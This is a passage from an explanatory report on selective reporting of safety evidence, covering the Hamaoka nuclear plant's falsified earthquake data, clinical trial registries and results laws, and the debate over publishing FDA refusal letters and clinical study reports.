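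The second method began in 2018, after the NRA told the company to account for a fault near the plant and to assume that earthquakes could start at a shallower depth. When the first method gave no suitable wave, staff put all the simulations, about 2,000 in the company's example, into a spreadsheet. They picked out waves that stayed within the plant's existing design limit and chose one. They then selected 19 other waves so that the chosen one would be closest to the average.

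By March 2026 the company had confirmed the first method in at least 105 cases from the contractor's reports. Staff said they had used the second in 80, but the reports confirmed only three. Another 77 cases were unclear. A committee of outside lawyers later found false explanations, concealment or other improper practices in at least 208 of the 225 cases, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). It could not judge the other 17 for lack of records, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026).

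The first method is selective reporting, made worse by a false account of the procedure. Every simulated wave was a genuine result, but the company withheld the sets it did not like. The second method is better described as falsification because, although the simulations were genuine, staff manufactured the comparison meant to justify the choice.

It is still unclear how much the company understated the danger, and in March it had not worked out what an honest calculation would give. Kamisawa (2026), in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for a Japanese anti-nuclear group, suggests that staff were trying to keep the horizontal shaking from going far above 1,200 gal, a little more than the acceleration of gravity. He calls this a guess, but the company's own account of the spreadsheet supports it. Staff looked for waves that fitted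 the design limit and sometimes checked their choice with the engineers responsible for the plant's earthquake resistance. No reactor has run on the disputed figures, because Hamaoka has been shut throughout.

### How the Hamaoka case came out

From August 2018, staff in the department repeatedly complained that the review documents did not describe the department's actual work, but nobody corrected the documents. The company's senior management dismissed whistleblowers' concerns in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). In September 2023, after a nine-year review, the NRA accepted the figure of 1,200 gal.

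A whistleblower's tip then reached the NRA, which began asking questions in May 2025. At its fourth meeting with the company, in October, it asked for the contractor's original reports. The reports contained the evidence, including a note that someone had swapped waves in the calculation for the nearby fault. Within a month, the department told the company's compliance office that it could not give the NRA a reasonable explanation. Chubu Electric informed the NRA in December and the public on January 5, 2026.

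Two days later the NRA suspended its review, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*, and it soon ordered a formal report (2026) from the company. After an inspection of the plant, NRA staff said the data fraud had continued during their inquiry, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026).

The lawyers' committee blamed the manipulation on pressure to restart the reactors. Top managers had made an early restart a main business target and harshly reprimanded the team for delays, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026). The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation, but both resigned in September. The company withdrew its applications to restart the two reactors, abandoning more than a decade of work on the review.

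Individual penalties were lighter. In November Chubu Electric asked seven former executives to return half their monthly pay for 2 to 24 months. It made two employees resign and suspended four others, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). One of the seven was the former chairman, who was president during some of the misconduct. *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026) reports that the president who resigned in September faced no penalty because the company had not confirmed that he was directly involved.

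The NRA has not decided how to prevent a repeat. On November 24, a Communist member of parliament, Kotaro Tatsumi, urged it to run its own calculations. He said the lawyers' committee had found that staff feared such a cross-check most. The NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, refused, but said the agency was considering requiring companies to keep important data traceable, according to the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata (2026).

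Traceable data would have helped, since the contractor's note about swapped waves was available. But the contractor's reports left 77 cases unclear, so the rule would need to cover discarded simulations as well as the chosen ones, and someone at the NRA would have to read the data.

The NRA could cross-check a sample of the 225 cases instead of all of them. If the company had chosen fairly, its wave should be weaker than a newly simulated one from the NRA about half the time. In ten unrelated cases, the chance that the company's wave would be weaker every time is only about 1 in 1,000. Many of the Hamaoka cases share the same fault models, so the NRA would have to choose the ten carefully. It would also need staff or contractors who could run the simulations.

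Chubu Electric intends to apply again. It says outside experts will check whether others can reproduce its earthquake calculations and whether it chose the representative waves properly. It must report to the industry minister on its reforms by March 31, 2027.

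## Do registries and results laws stop selective reporting?

At Hamaoka, the regulator could not tell how many simulations Chubu Electric had run and discarded. Doctors have the same problem when a company shows them two favorable trials and they don't know whether it ran two or ten. A trial registry shows how many trials there were, because the sponsor registers each one before it knows which will have unfavorable results.

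### What a registry entry can reveal

The largest registry is ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Library of Medicine opened in 2000. It held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. Each study gets a number that readers can use to match a journal article to its entry. Different parts of the entry help readers detect different omissions.

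| Part of the entry | What it contains | What a reader can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Number and date | When the sponsor registered the trial | A trial with no article, or one registered after it began |
| Patients | Planned number, then actual number | Patients missing from the published analysis |
| Primary outcome | The measure and the time point | A switched outcome or time point |
| Completion date | Expected date, then actual date | Overdue results |
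| Results tables | Figures for each registered outcome | Outcomes missing from the article |
| Harms | Deaths and serious adverse events in each group, and the period covered | Harms missing from the article |
| History | Every earlier version of the entry | An outcome that changed after the trial ended |

Since January 2017, sponsors reporting results under US law have had to include in the table of harms the number of deaths from any cause in each group. If this rule had applied to the Alzheimer's trials of Vioxx, doctors could have seen that more patients died on Vioxx than on placebo. Merck would still have chosen the period over which to count deaths, but it would have had to state it, and a careful reader could have noticed that the two trials used different periods.

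A registry can't help with a trial that nobody registered, or with an analysis that stays in a company's files. Registry entries also need to be precise, because a vague primary outcome leaves the sponsor as much choice as a vague protocol does.

### From a journal rule to a legal duty

Medical journals applied the first effective pressure. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include The Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine, announced that its member journals would not publish unregistered trials. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling from July 2005, and older trials had until September 2005 to register. ClinicalTrials.gov grew from about 13,000 entries in May 2005 to nearly 23,000 in October.

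The rule worked because a company that skipped registration lost the chance to publish a successful trial in a leading journal. But editors can only refuse articles they receive, so it took legislation to make companies publish failed ones.

| Rule | Applies from | Deadline for results | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal editors' policy | July 2005 | None | Journals refuse the article |
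| US law of 2007 and its 2016 regulation | January 2017 for the full rules | One year after the last measurement of the primary outcome | Up to $10,000 a day |
| EU clinical trials regulation | January 2022 | One year after the trial ends | Fines set by each country |
| UK regulations | April 2026 | One year after the trial ends | Prosecution, or refusal of new trials |

The US law covers most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, but not the earliest phase of drug testing or small feasibility studies of devices. At first, sponsors did not have to post results for products that the FDA had not approved. The 2016 regulation closed this large gap, and sponsors must now report results whether or not the product reaches the market, according to *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner. They must also post the protocol and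 the statistical analysis plan with the results. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to post results to trials from 2007 to 2017 of products that the FDA later approved.

The AllTrials campaign, which began in January 2013, pressed for results from old trials as well as new ones. GSK signed up the next month, less than a year after agreeing to plead guilty over Avandia. In 2015 the WHO issued a statement that all trials should report their results. Ben Goldacre, a physician and one of the campaign's founders, welcomed the statement but argued in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015) that it needed public audits of compliance. His group at Oxford later built such an audit for the US law because, according to the Bennett Institute's *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, the FDA was not tracking compliance publicly.

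In Europe's newer system, sponsors apply for permission to run a trial through the same database that serves as the public registry, so a company can't get approval for a drug trial and then neglect to register it.

The United Kingdom was the latest to legislate. Under *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), a sponsor must register a drug trial before recruiting the first participant or within 90 days of approval, whichever comes first. It must publish a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end and offer participants a version they can understand. Sponsors can ask to delay publication by 30 months at a time, for example to protect commercial secrets, up to a total of ten years. A drug can reach the market and be widely prescribed in that time, so much of the law's effect will depend on how readily officials grant these delays.

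### How many American trials comply?

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, examined all 4,209 trials whose results came due under the US law between March 2018 and September 2019. Sponsors reported 1,722 of them (41 percent) within the one-year deadline and another 964 (23 percent) late. The remaining 1,523 (36 percent) still had no results when the study ended. Compliance was not improving, and the researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely reason.

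The FDA (2026) later reported in a press release that 29.6 percent of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. It is hard to tell whether this is an improvement on the Oxford study's 36 percent, because the trials in that study were at most a year and a half overdue. The FDA's count has no such limit, and sponsors of older trials have had longer to post their results.

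Both figures also overstate how much evidence is missing altogether, because sponsors may publish in a journal instead. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46 percent had results in a registry, but 81 percent had reported results within five years when articles and conference abstracts were counted too. Articles only partly replace registry entries, though, because the registry's tables have fixed rows for outcomes and harms and no written conclusion, which leaves less room for spin.

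The law also covers only a minority of the studies in ClinicalTrials.gov. It excludes observational studies and first tests in people. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only four of the 1,468 trials without results in October 2020 broke the US law.

### Warnings without fines

On paper, the American penalty is severe. The FDA first sends a "Pre-Notice" asking the sponsor to correct the problem. If that fails, it can send a formal Notice of Noncompliance. A sponsor that does not act within 30 days becomes liable for fines of $10,000 a day, which could reach $3.65 million over a further year.

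In practice, FDA rarely goes beyond the first letter, the Pre-Notice. By April 24, 2026, it had sent 232 Pre-Notices since 2013 and eight formal Notices since 2021, according to *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026), a post by two lawyers who specialize in FDA rules. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* lists the eight recipients and shows no fine for any of them. Two are individual doctors, one is a foundation, and the other five are mostly small companies.

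On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Some had already submitted results that had not yet passed the National Library of Medicine's quality checks, so the 3,000 trials include some whose sponsors had tried to comply. In October the agency followed up with noncompliance letters to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*).

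There is an argument for relying on letters rather than fines. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group that wants tougher enforcement, acknowledges that the few Notices the FDA has issued were "highly successful" in getting results reported. If a letter is enough, the agency can skip the fine, but it should then send many more letters. The eight formal Notices amount to roughly one for every 400 trials in the March mailing. A sponsor that ignores the deadline is very unlikely to get a Notice, and if it does, it can still avoid a fine by reporting then.

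UAEM also asked the FDA to publish its Pre-Notices, and the FDA (2024) replied formally. A spokesperson told the trade publication Regulatory Focus that the agency now publishes them (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*). Publicity costs the FDA almost nothing, and a large company may dislike it more than a fine it does not expect to pay.

### Reminders in Europe

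European regulators have better evidence that reminders work. Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues (2018), in *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register*, studied Europe's older registry, where sponsors were supposed to post results within a year. Of 7,274 trials with results due, 49.5 percent had posted results, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Half of EU clinical trials not complying with guidelines, study finds*. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68.1 percent of their trials, and non-commercial sponsors, such as universities, for 11.0 percent.

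The European Medicines Agency then began emailing sponsors whose results were overdue. The share of due trials with results later reached 83.6 percent, according to CenterWatch's *EU Seeing Success in Trial Transparency, but Some Nations Holding Back*, even though the authorities could not yet fine anyone. That is a large improvement for an inexpensive measure, but the Oxford group had also begun to put pressure on sponsors by publishing each one's record.

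The new EU system started badly despite being backed by law. In *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law*, Till Bruckner, who runs the campaign group TranspariMED, reports on a study he led of the first 234 trials whose results were due. Sponsors posted results on time for 116 trials and late for 20, and posted nothing substantive for 98 (42 percent). These trials were the first to finish out of more than 8,400 in the registry, and they may not be typical, because trials that end so early are more likely to be short or abandoned.

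The researchers also found 47 supposed results documents that left out a primary outcome, the number of participants or both. In some cases they could not tell whether the trial had recruited anyone. Sponsors could apparently upload any PDF, because no regulator checked what was in it.

Twenty health groups complained to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in June 2026. In their reply, *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (EMA, 2026), the regulators promised automatic emails, better monitoring and published figures. By November, the agency was reporting that results were missing for fewer than 10 percent of the trials that were due to report them, according to Bruckner's *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting* (2026).

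Some of that improvement may come from the way the agency counts. Regulators still do not seem to check the content of uploads. If all 47 defective documents had belonged to different trials among the 98, counting uploads alone would have put the missing share at 22 percent instead of 42. Unlike outsiders, the agency also knows which sponsors have received extensions. An independent dashboard built in Poland gives a different rate.

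National regulators in Europe decide whether to impose fines, and their willingness varies. An earlier report, described in Bruckner's *New report flags gaps in clinical trial regulations across Europe*, found that regulators in seven EU countries could impose fines of up to €250,000, while those in France, Italy, Spain and Sweden seemed to be doing little or nothing about missing results.

In Britain before the new law, it was much easier to get sponsors to register trials than to report their results. Of 1,346 trials that won ethical approval in 2024, 94 percent were registered or being registered, according to the Health Research Authority's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026). Among trials that ended in 2023, only 32 percent of sponsors said they had published results in a registry, 44 percent said they had not, and 24 percent did not send in a final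 report.

Since April 28, 2026, failing to register a drug trial or publish its results has been an offense. *Clinical trials regulations* (Collett, 2026) explains that the regulator can also refuse to approve a sponsor's new trials while its old ones remain unreported. Refusal is probably the stronger threat, because a drug company or university hospital that could not start its next trial would have an immediate reason to report its last one, and the regulator would not have to go to court.

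### Concealment or neglect?

When the FDA announced its reminders, Marty Makary, then its commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results". Industry lawyers Wicks and Clissold acknowledge that some sponsors may be hiding results, but in their experience most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over who was responsible. Sometimes the sponsor has gone out of business. Stephanie Agu and Heidi Gertner of the law firm Hogan Lovells told Regulatory Focus that researchers often do not know they have to report results and assume that publishing a journal article is enough.

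The pattern of compliance gives the lawyers some support. In the Oxford study of the US law, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside government, and sponsors with many trials did far better than those with few. According to Scimex's summary, 52 percent of the trials had non-industry sponsors. If the main cause of late reporting were a wish to protect sales, companies should have done worse. Universities usually have no product to protect, and they often have nobody whose job is to file the results.

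Reporting is a burden for academic sponsors. They have to put their data into the registry's tables and answer queries from registry staff, often after the grant has ended and the trial's staff have left. Mayo-Wilson, Heyward and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical trial registration and reporting*, surveyed American academic organizations and found that the typical one devoted less than a tenth of a full-time job to registration and reporting. The cost is small compared with that of a trial, so the burden is mainly a reason to include reporting in the grant. The US National Institutes of Health can also withhold money from researchers with overdue results, which may influence a university more than a letter from the FDA.

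The complaint that the rules are ambiguous is more convincing. A sponsor has to work out whether the American law covers its trial and when the reporting period began, and a company seeking approval can certify that it is entitled to a delay. European regulators had to expand their guidance in 2026 to explain what sponsors should report when a trial stops early. One national regulator told TranspariMED that it could not identify the overdue trials it was supposed to police.

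A high compliance rate does not rule out concealment. A company that reports nine trials out of ten may have left out the one that matters. Compliance figures count trials regardless of their findings, so they cannot show whether the missing results are worse than the rest. To find that out, researchers have to compare the reported results with a fuller source, as Turner and colleagues did with the FDA's files.

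### Do registered trials give more honest results?

The most striking evidence that registration changes results comes from heart disease. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 percent) published later. The difference is much too large to be chance, and only the later trials' investigators had to name a primary outcome in a public registry.

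Another of their findings suggests how registration could have had this effect. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome. If the investigators had been free to present that benefit as the main result, as many as 14 of the 25 (56 percent) could have looked successful, almost the same share as before 2000.

The comparison still can't show that registration was the cause, because other things changed over the same decades. Doctors began giving most heart patients statins and better blood pressure drugs, which left less for a new treatment to add. Researchers may also have tested the most promising ideas first. Kaplan and Irvin recorded whether investigators had registered a trial before publishing it, which is a weaker test than whether they had registered it before enrolling patients. Large heart trials take years, so some of those published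 soon after 2000 must have started before the registry existed. The trials were also publicly funded, and no company was deciding what to publish.

Newer antidepressant trials were reported more openly than older ones, which is also consistent with a benefit from registration. But this was another before-and-after comparison, and it covered only a few drugs.

Registration has not ended outcome switching, since the gastroenterology and liver articles behind the estimate of one in four all had registry entries. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) examined late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and early 2017. In 74 percent, at least one result in the article differed from the registry's version. That figure includes any kind of discrepancy, so it is weak evidence of how often the differences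 made a drug look better.

Registration lets outsiders detect switched outcomes, which once required a subpoena or a cooperative ethics committee. But no one is responsible for checking for them. The National Library of Medicine reviews registry entries for completeness and obvious errors but does not compare them with later articles, and journals largely ignored the discrepancies that the COMPare team reported to them.

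### Europe's rule for food-safety studies

Since March 27, 2021, the European Union has applied the registry idea to pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products that need a safety assessment from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Before a company commissions a study to support an application, it must notify EFSA of the study's title, scope, laboratory and planned dates. The laboratory must also notify EFSA, so a company could hide a study only if the laboratory also failed to report it.

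When the application arrives, EFSA can compare it with the list. If a notified study is missing, or the application includes a study that nobody notified, the application is invalid unless the company gives a valid reason. The company can apply again once it has supplied what was missing, but the authorities wait six months before checking the new application. If EFSA discovers the gap during its assessment, it suspends its deadline until six months after the company submits the data.

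This penalty avoids the main weakness of the American results law because no official has to decide to prosecute or calculate a fine. A six-month delay can cost the maker of a profitable pesticide more than €250,000, and it comes when the company most wants the regulator's cooperation. The penalty is harsh on an honest company that forgot a form, which faces the same delay unless it has a valid reason.

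The rule has had limited reach so far because it excludes older studies, such as the nine that Mie and Rudén found missing from European applications. Pesticide applications use studies from many years, so companies will rely partly on unlisted ones for some time. The list also records only a study's existence and purpose, so EFSA's scientists still have to read the data.

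## Should safety evidence go to the public or only to the regulator?

A list of studies helps only if somebody reads the results. Companies generally argue that the regulator can do this for everyone, while many researchers want to read the evidence themselves. The argument has mostly been about companies' clinical study reports and the complete response letters in which the FDA explains why it declined to approve an application.

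### The case for confidentiality

Companies worry most that publication will help their competitors. A rival can learn how to design a trial from a clinical study report, and which mistakes to avoid from a refusal letter. The law firm Covington & Burling made this argument in an April 2026 petition to the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company, saying that a refusal letter gives competitors "a detailed roadmap of how to avoid the cited deficiencies". Companies may become less willing to take on risky drugs if they pay for a failed trial and their rivals can use the lessons for free.

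Patients' privacy is another concern. Clinical study reports include accounts of people who died or became seriously ill during a trial. Removing names may not be enough, because a patient's age, hospital and rare disease can together identify them.

Publication also lets people with little skill or strong opinions analyze the data. An outsider who tests twenty outcomes can find a false danger as easily as a company can find a false success, and frightened patients may then stop taking a drug that helps them. In 2012 four European regulators, giving their personal views, warned that outside analysts can have competing interests that are not financial, according to Medical Xpress' *Tamiflu* (2012). But they also called the limited access of the time "neither desirable nor realistic".

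Companies and officials may also be less frank with each other if they expect outsiders to read what they write. A company might ask the agency fewer questions, and reviewers might write vaguer letters. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that releasing letters on unapproved drugs breaks FDA regulations and may hinder the agency's discussions with companies, according to *Expert*, a report on her talk by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

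### The case for publication

Regulators can miss gaps in the evidence they receive. The EMA lacked full reports on many Tamiflu trials, and nobody there seems to have noticed until outsiders asked. In the Vioxx case, James Wright was able to point out the three missing heart attacks in 2002 because the FDA had posted the data.

Regulators decide whether a company may sell a drug, but doctors also need the evidence to decide who should take it, and governments and insurers need it to decide whether to pay for it. The officials who stockpiled Tamiflu needed to know whether it kept people out of the hospital, a claim the FDA had not accepted. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar added an ethical argument in 2012: people volunteer for trials partly to contribute to medical knowledge, and secrecy wastes that contribution.

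Finally, publication should deter misstatement, because a company is less likely to call a refusal a minor setback if anyone can read the regulator's letter the next day.

Privacy is a good reason to edit clinical study reports before publication, but it hardly applies to refusal letters, which contain little about individual patients. The argument that publication makes companies less candid is weak for drug applications, because a company that wants approval has to submit its evidence either way. It is stronger for information that companies volunteer, such as chemical companies' optional reports to the EPA.

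Disclosure does help rivals, as the competition argument claims. But *Who Owns the FDA's Thinking?*, a post by learninghealthadam, argues that the "trial and error" the petition wants to protect consists largely of experiments on human volunteers. If one company's failure could spare volunteers in another company's trial from the same mistake, keeping it secret is hard to justify. The first company would still have its patents and its head start. Companies raised similar objections to ClinicalTrials.gov, and the government opened it anyway.

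### Europe publishes the reports

The EMA began posting clinical reports on new drugs in October 2016, under a policy it had adopted two years earlier. It publishes the company's summaries and its clinical study reports, including the protocols and statistical methods that Roche had withheld from the Tamiflu reviewers. The policy also covers drugs the agency refuses and applications companies withdraw, but it left data on individual patients for a later phase.

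The European Medicines Agency (EMA) lets anyone read the reports if they register and agree not to use them to get a competing product approved. Companies may propose redactions but must justify them, and the agency makes the final decision. In the first year, the EMA published more than a million pages on about 50 medicines and redacted commercial information on only a tiny fraction of the pages. Either most of the material was not sensitive or the companies could not persuade the agency that it was.

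The European Medicines Agency stopped publishing clinical reports in 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam and it cut back on work it considered less urgent. It made an exception for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments, and resumed publishing reports on new drugs in September 2023. During the gap, researchers could still request documents under the EU's access law, but they had to know what to ask for and wait for an answer. The EPA stopped posting chemical risk reports around the same time, after one employee retired. In both cases, publication depended on staff whom the agency could assign elsewhere.

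Companies had meanwhile tried to establish in court that such documents were confidential. PTC Therapeutics objected when the EMA agreed to give another company a report on a trial of Translarna, PTC's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. The EMA had already removed some passages, but PTC argued that the agency should presume the entire report confidential. MSD Animal Health made a similar argument about toxicity studies of Bravecto, a flea and tick treatment for dogs.

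The EU's Court of Justice rejected both appeals on January 22, 2020, ruling that the agency did not have to presume that such reports were confidential. A company that wants to keep a passage secret has to explain specifically how releasing it would cause harm. The Court's own adviser, Advocate General Gerard Hogan, had recommended a presumption of confidentiality.

These rulings matter because a researcher who has not read a passage can rarely argue about it as well as the company that has. The Court's approach requires the company to show why the passage should stay secret, whereas a presumption of secrecy would require the researcher to show why it should be public.

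### What companies said about their refusals

The FDA traditionally published its refusal letters only if it later approved the drug. Until then, the public usually had only the company's account of why the agency had said no.

In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 complete response letters with the press releases, if any, that the companies issued afterwards. They checked whether the press releases mentioned each of the 687 separate reasons for refusal in the letters. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* and Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) give the main counts.

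| What the FDA's letters contained | Number | Matched in press releases |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusal | 687 | 93 (14 percent) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59 percent) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14 percent) |

(Applied Clinical Trials attributes the last two rows to the letters that the FDA released in 2025, but they come from the 2015 study.)

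Companies issued no press release for almost one letter in five, according to Bloomberg (2025). The FDA often quotes a related figure, that companies left out 85 percent of its concerns about safety and efficacy.

The 14 percent in the first row may make companies look worse than they were. The letters gave an average of 11 reasons each, and a press release that left out a minor labeling problem did not mislead anyone. The omissions in the other rows are more troubling. A demand for another trial can delay a drug by years, and 13 of the 32 companies that received one did not mention it. An excess of deaths is the most important thing a letter could report, and six of the seven companies told of one left it out.

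The study measured what companies told the public after a refusal, not whether they had given the FDA all their evidence. Lurie also has a position in this debate. He later became president of the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group whose report on the FDA, CSPI (2026), makes 32 recommendations for greater openness. The counts are still easy to check for any letter that is now public.

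### The FDA starts, stops and starts again

The FDA had considered publishing the letters in 2010, when its transparency task force recommended it. Companies objected, and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb supported the idea before he became commissioner in 2017 but abandoned it in office. He later said the obstacle was the number of people needed to redact the letters, not the industry's objections.

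The agency finally changed course in 2025 under Marty Makary.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | The FDA posts more than 200 letters about drugs it has since approved. |
| September 4, 2025 | It posts 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promises to release new ones promptly. |
| April 20, 2026 | Covington & Burling files the unnamed company's petition. |
| Late April 2026 | The FDA stops posting letters without announcing it. |
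| July 8, 2026 | The health department confirms the pause. |
| July 10, 2026 | The FDA posts 14 more letters, and the department soon says that the pause is over. |
| November 12, 2026 | Fierce Pharma reports that the releases appear to have paused again. |

*Improved Public Information About FDA Rejection Letters* (2025), from the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, reports that all but about 14 of the letters in the first batch were already public, so the main change was that they became easier to find. The September batch was a bigger change because it covered drugs that the FDA had not approved. The FDA said it would remove trade secrets and personal information but keep the companies' names.

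The petition formally asked only that the FDA let the company propose redactions before posting a letter and, if they disagreed, give it a few days to go to court. The FDA already does this when someone requests documents under the Freedom of Information Act. By the end, however, the petition argued that the releases were illegal and should stop immediately (Dickos and Butler, 2026, *CRL Release Update*).

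Its best argument is that FDA regulations generally forbid the agency from revealing an unapproved application whose existence is not already public. Covington counted 127 published letters on unapproved applications and found that at least 36 of the applications had not been disclosed before. The agency seems to have seen the problem. Makary asked Congress in April 2026 for explicit authority to disclose safety and efficacy concerns from the letters, and the FDA planned a rule ending the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. Fierce Biotech described the rule in July as already proposed, but *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists it among planned rules, with a proposal due in October. Agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years.

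Another of the petition's counts supports making the letters public. Fierce Pharma's *FDA citizen petition calls on agency to tighten up CRL disclosure practices* reports that in at least 61 of the 127 cases, the refusal itself was not public when the FDA released the letter. Some of those companies may have had no shareholders to inform, but without the letters, people would not have known about nearly half of these refusals.

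The policy's future is uncertain. Makary left the FDA in May. On October 2 the agency published a "transparency roadmap", *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), promising to be as open as possible about the reasons for its decisions. Less than six weeks later, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported the apparent second pause.

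### Has publication done any harm, or any good?

There is little evidence that publishing the letters has harmed companies. Covington cited four letters in which it said the FDA had left sensitive details of clinical problems unredacted. But the petition did not specifically accuse the agency of releasing a trade secret, and the industry lawyers Dickos and Butler had seen no wave of lawsuits by late April 2026.

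The lack of lawsuits is weak reassurance. A company that sued to hide an application would risk revealing it in a public case, and a company with a drug under review has reason not to antagonize the FDA. The petitioner itself withheld its name.

Small companies have the most to lose when the FDA publishes its refusal letters. Rachel Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, told BioSpace for *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures* that these companies often depend on a single product, so a published refusal can decide whether investors stay. That hurts the company, but if the letter is accurate, the investors were previously relying on an incomplete account. Publication is harder to justify when the letter is wrong. Capricor Therapeutics, which makes a cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, complained that the FDA had published its letter without warning and had misinterpreted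 its data. The FDA could easily answer this objection by posting the company's reply next to the letter.

The evidence that publication makes companies more honest is also thin, but it suggests that they do become more open. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, told BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* that companies now seem to give more detail about refusals, but that she had not seen a formal study. In February 2026 Disc Medicine published the FDA's letter refusing its drug bitopertin when it announced the decision. Lawyers have also changed their advice to companies. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) tells them to assume that every letter will become public and to avoid describing letters selectively, because shareholders could use any discrepancy in a lawsuit.

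Researchers could test whether publication works as a deterrent by repeating Lurie's comparison on refusals since September 2025. If it does, companies should now disclose far more than 59 percent of the FDA's requests for new trials. The pauses in publication may have weakened the effect, since a company is less likely to worry about a letter that might never be published.

It is even harder to show that publication changes regulators' decisions. Release of the full Tamiflu reports did not change the positions of American or British health agencies. The World Health Organization later downgraded the drug, but other studies had appeared by then. There is also little research on the opposing concern that disclosure reduces innovation.

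Refusal letters could not have exposed the worst omissions, because a letter gives the FDA's view of only the evidence it received. A letter written about Vioxx in 2001 would have relied on the count of deaths that Merck chose to send. Full clinical study reports are more useful for finding omissions, because outsiders can compare a report's tables with its protocol and with the journal article.

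### Between secrecy and full release

Most workable policies release only part of the evidence, delay its release, or limit who can see it. The main question about redaction is who decides what to remove. In Europe, companies can argue for redactions, but the agency makes the final decision. The FDA has decided alone, and Turow found the results sometimes "inconsistent and haphazard." Notifying companies before release would probably catch some mistakes, but they would fight hardest to redact the FDA's reasoning, which is the most useful part of a letter.

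A short deadline would limit those fights. Gabriela Lenarczyk, a legal researcher at the University of Copenhagen, suggests that companies identify each proposed redaction by page and line and explain why it is a trade secret (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*). She and her co-authors also want the FDA to set a deadline for posting each letter and to publish a neutral summary of any letter that redactions make unreadable. Redaction would still take staff time, which was Gottlieb's objection. In the Life Science Leader column, the head of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner raises the possibility of using AI to speed up redaction.

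Delayed release suits some documents better than others. Doctors lose little if a drug's clinical study reports are withheld until approval, because they can't prescribe it before then. Delay makes a refusal letter much less useful, because the company's version of events goes unchallenged while investors are buying shares and patients are deciding whether to join its next trial. The EMA posts a short explanation of a refusal on the Friday after its committee meets, and the full assessment two weeks after the European Commission's final decision.

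Supervised access is best for data on individual patients, which researchers need for a full reanalysis. A researcher submits a plan, signs an agreement and works on a secure system that doesn't allow the records to be copied. This protects privacy, and requiring the plan in advance discourages outsiders from searching the data until they find something alarming. Several drug companies share data through such platforms, and a similar arrangement could suit AI safety tests whose details would be dangerous to publish.

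The weakness of supervised access is that a company that controls it can turn away critics or attach conditions to what they may say, as Roche tried to do with the Tamiflu reviewers. An independent gatekeeper could protect patients' records while leaving researchers free to publish whatever they find.

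## What do independent reanalyses of company data find?

Outside researchers have had supervised access to company trial data for more than a decade. They have used it to reanalyze trials of an antidepressant for teenagers and of a bone-growth protein, and in both cases found less benefit and more harm than the journal articles had reported.

### What patient-level data add

Company staff summarize a trial's safety data several times before anyone outside the company sees them. A doctor writes a few words on a patient's case report form. Staff copy the words into a database and give each entry a standard term, and statisticians count the terms for the tables in the clinical study report. Those tables may show that six patients on the drug had "emotional lability" without describing what the patients did.

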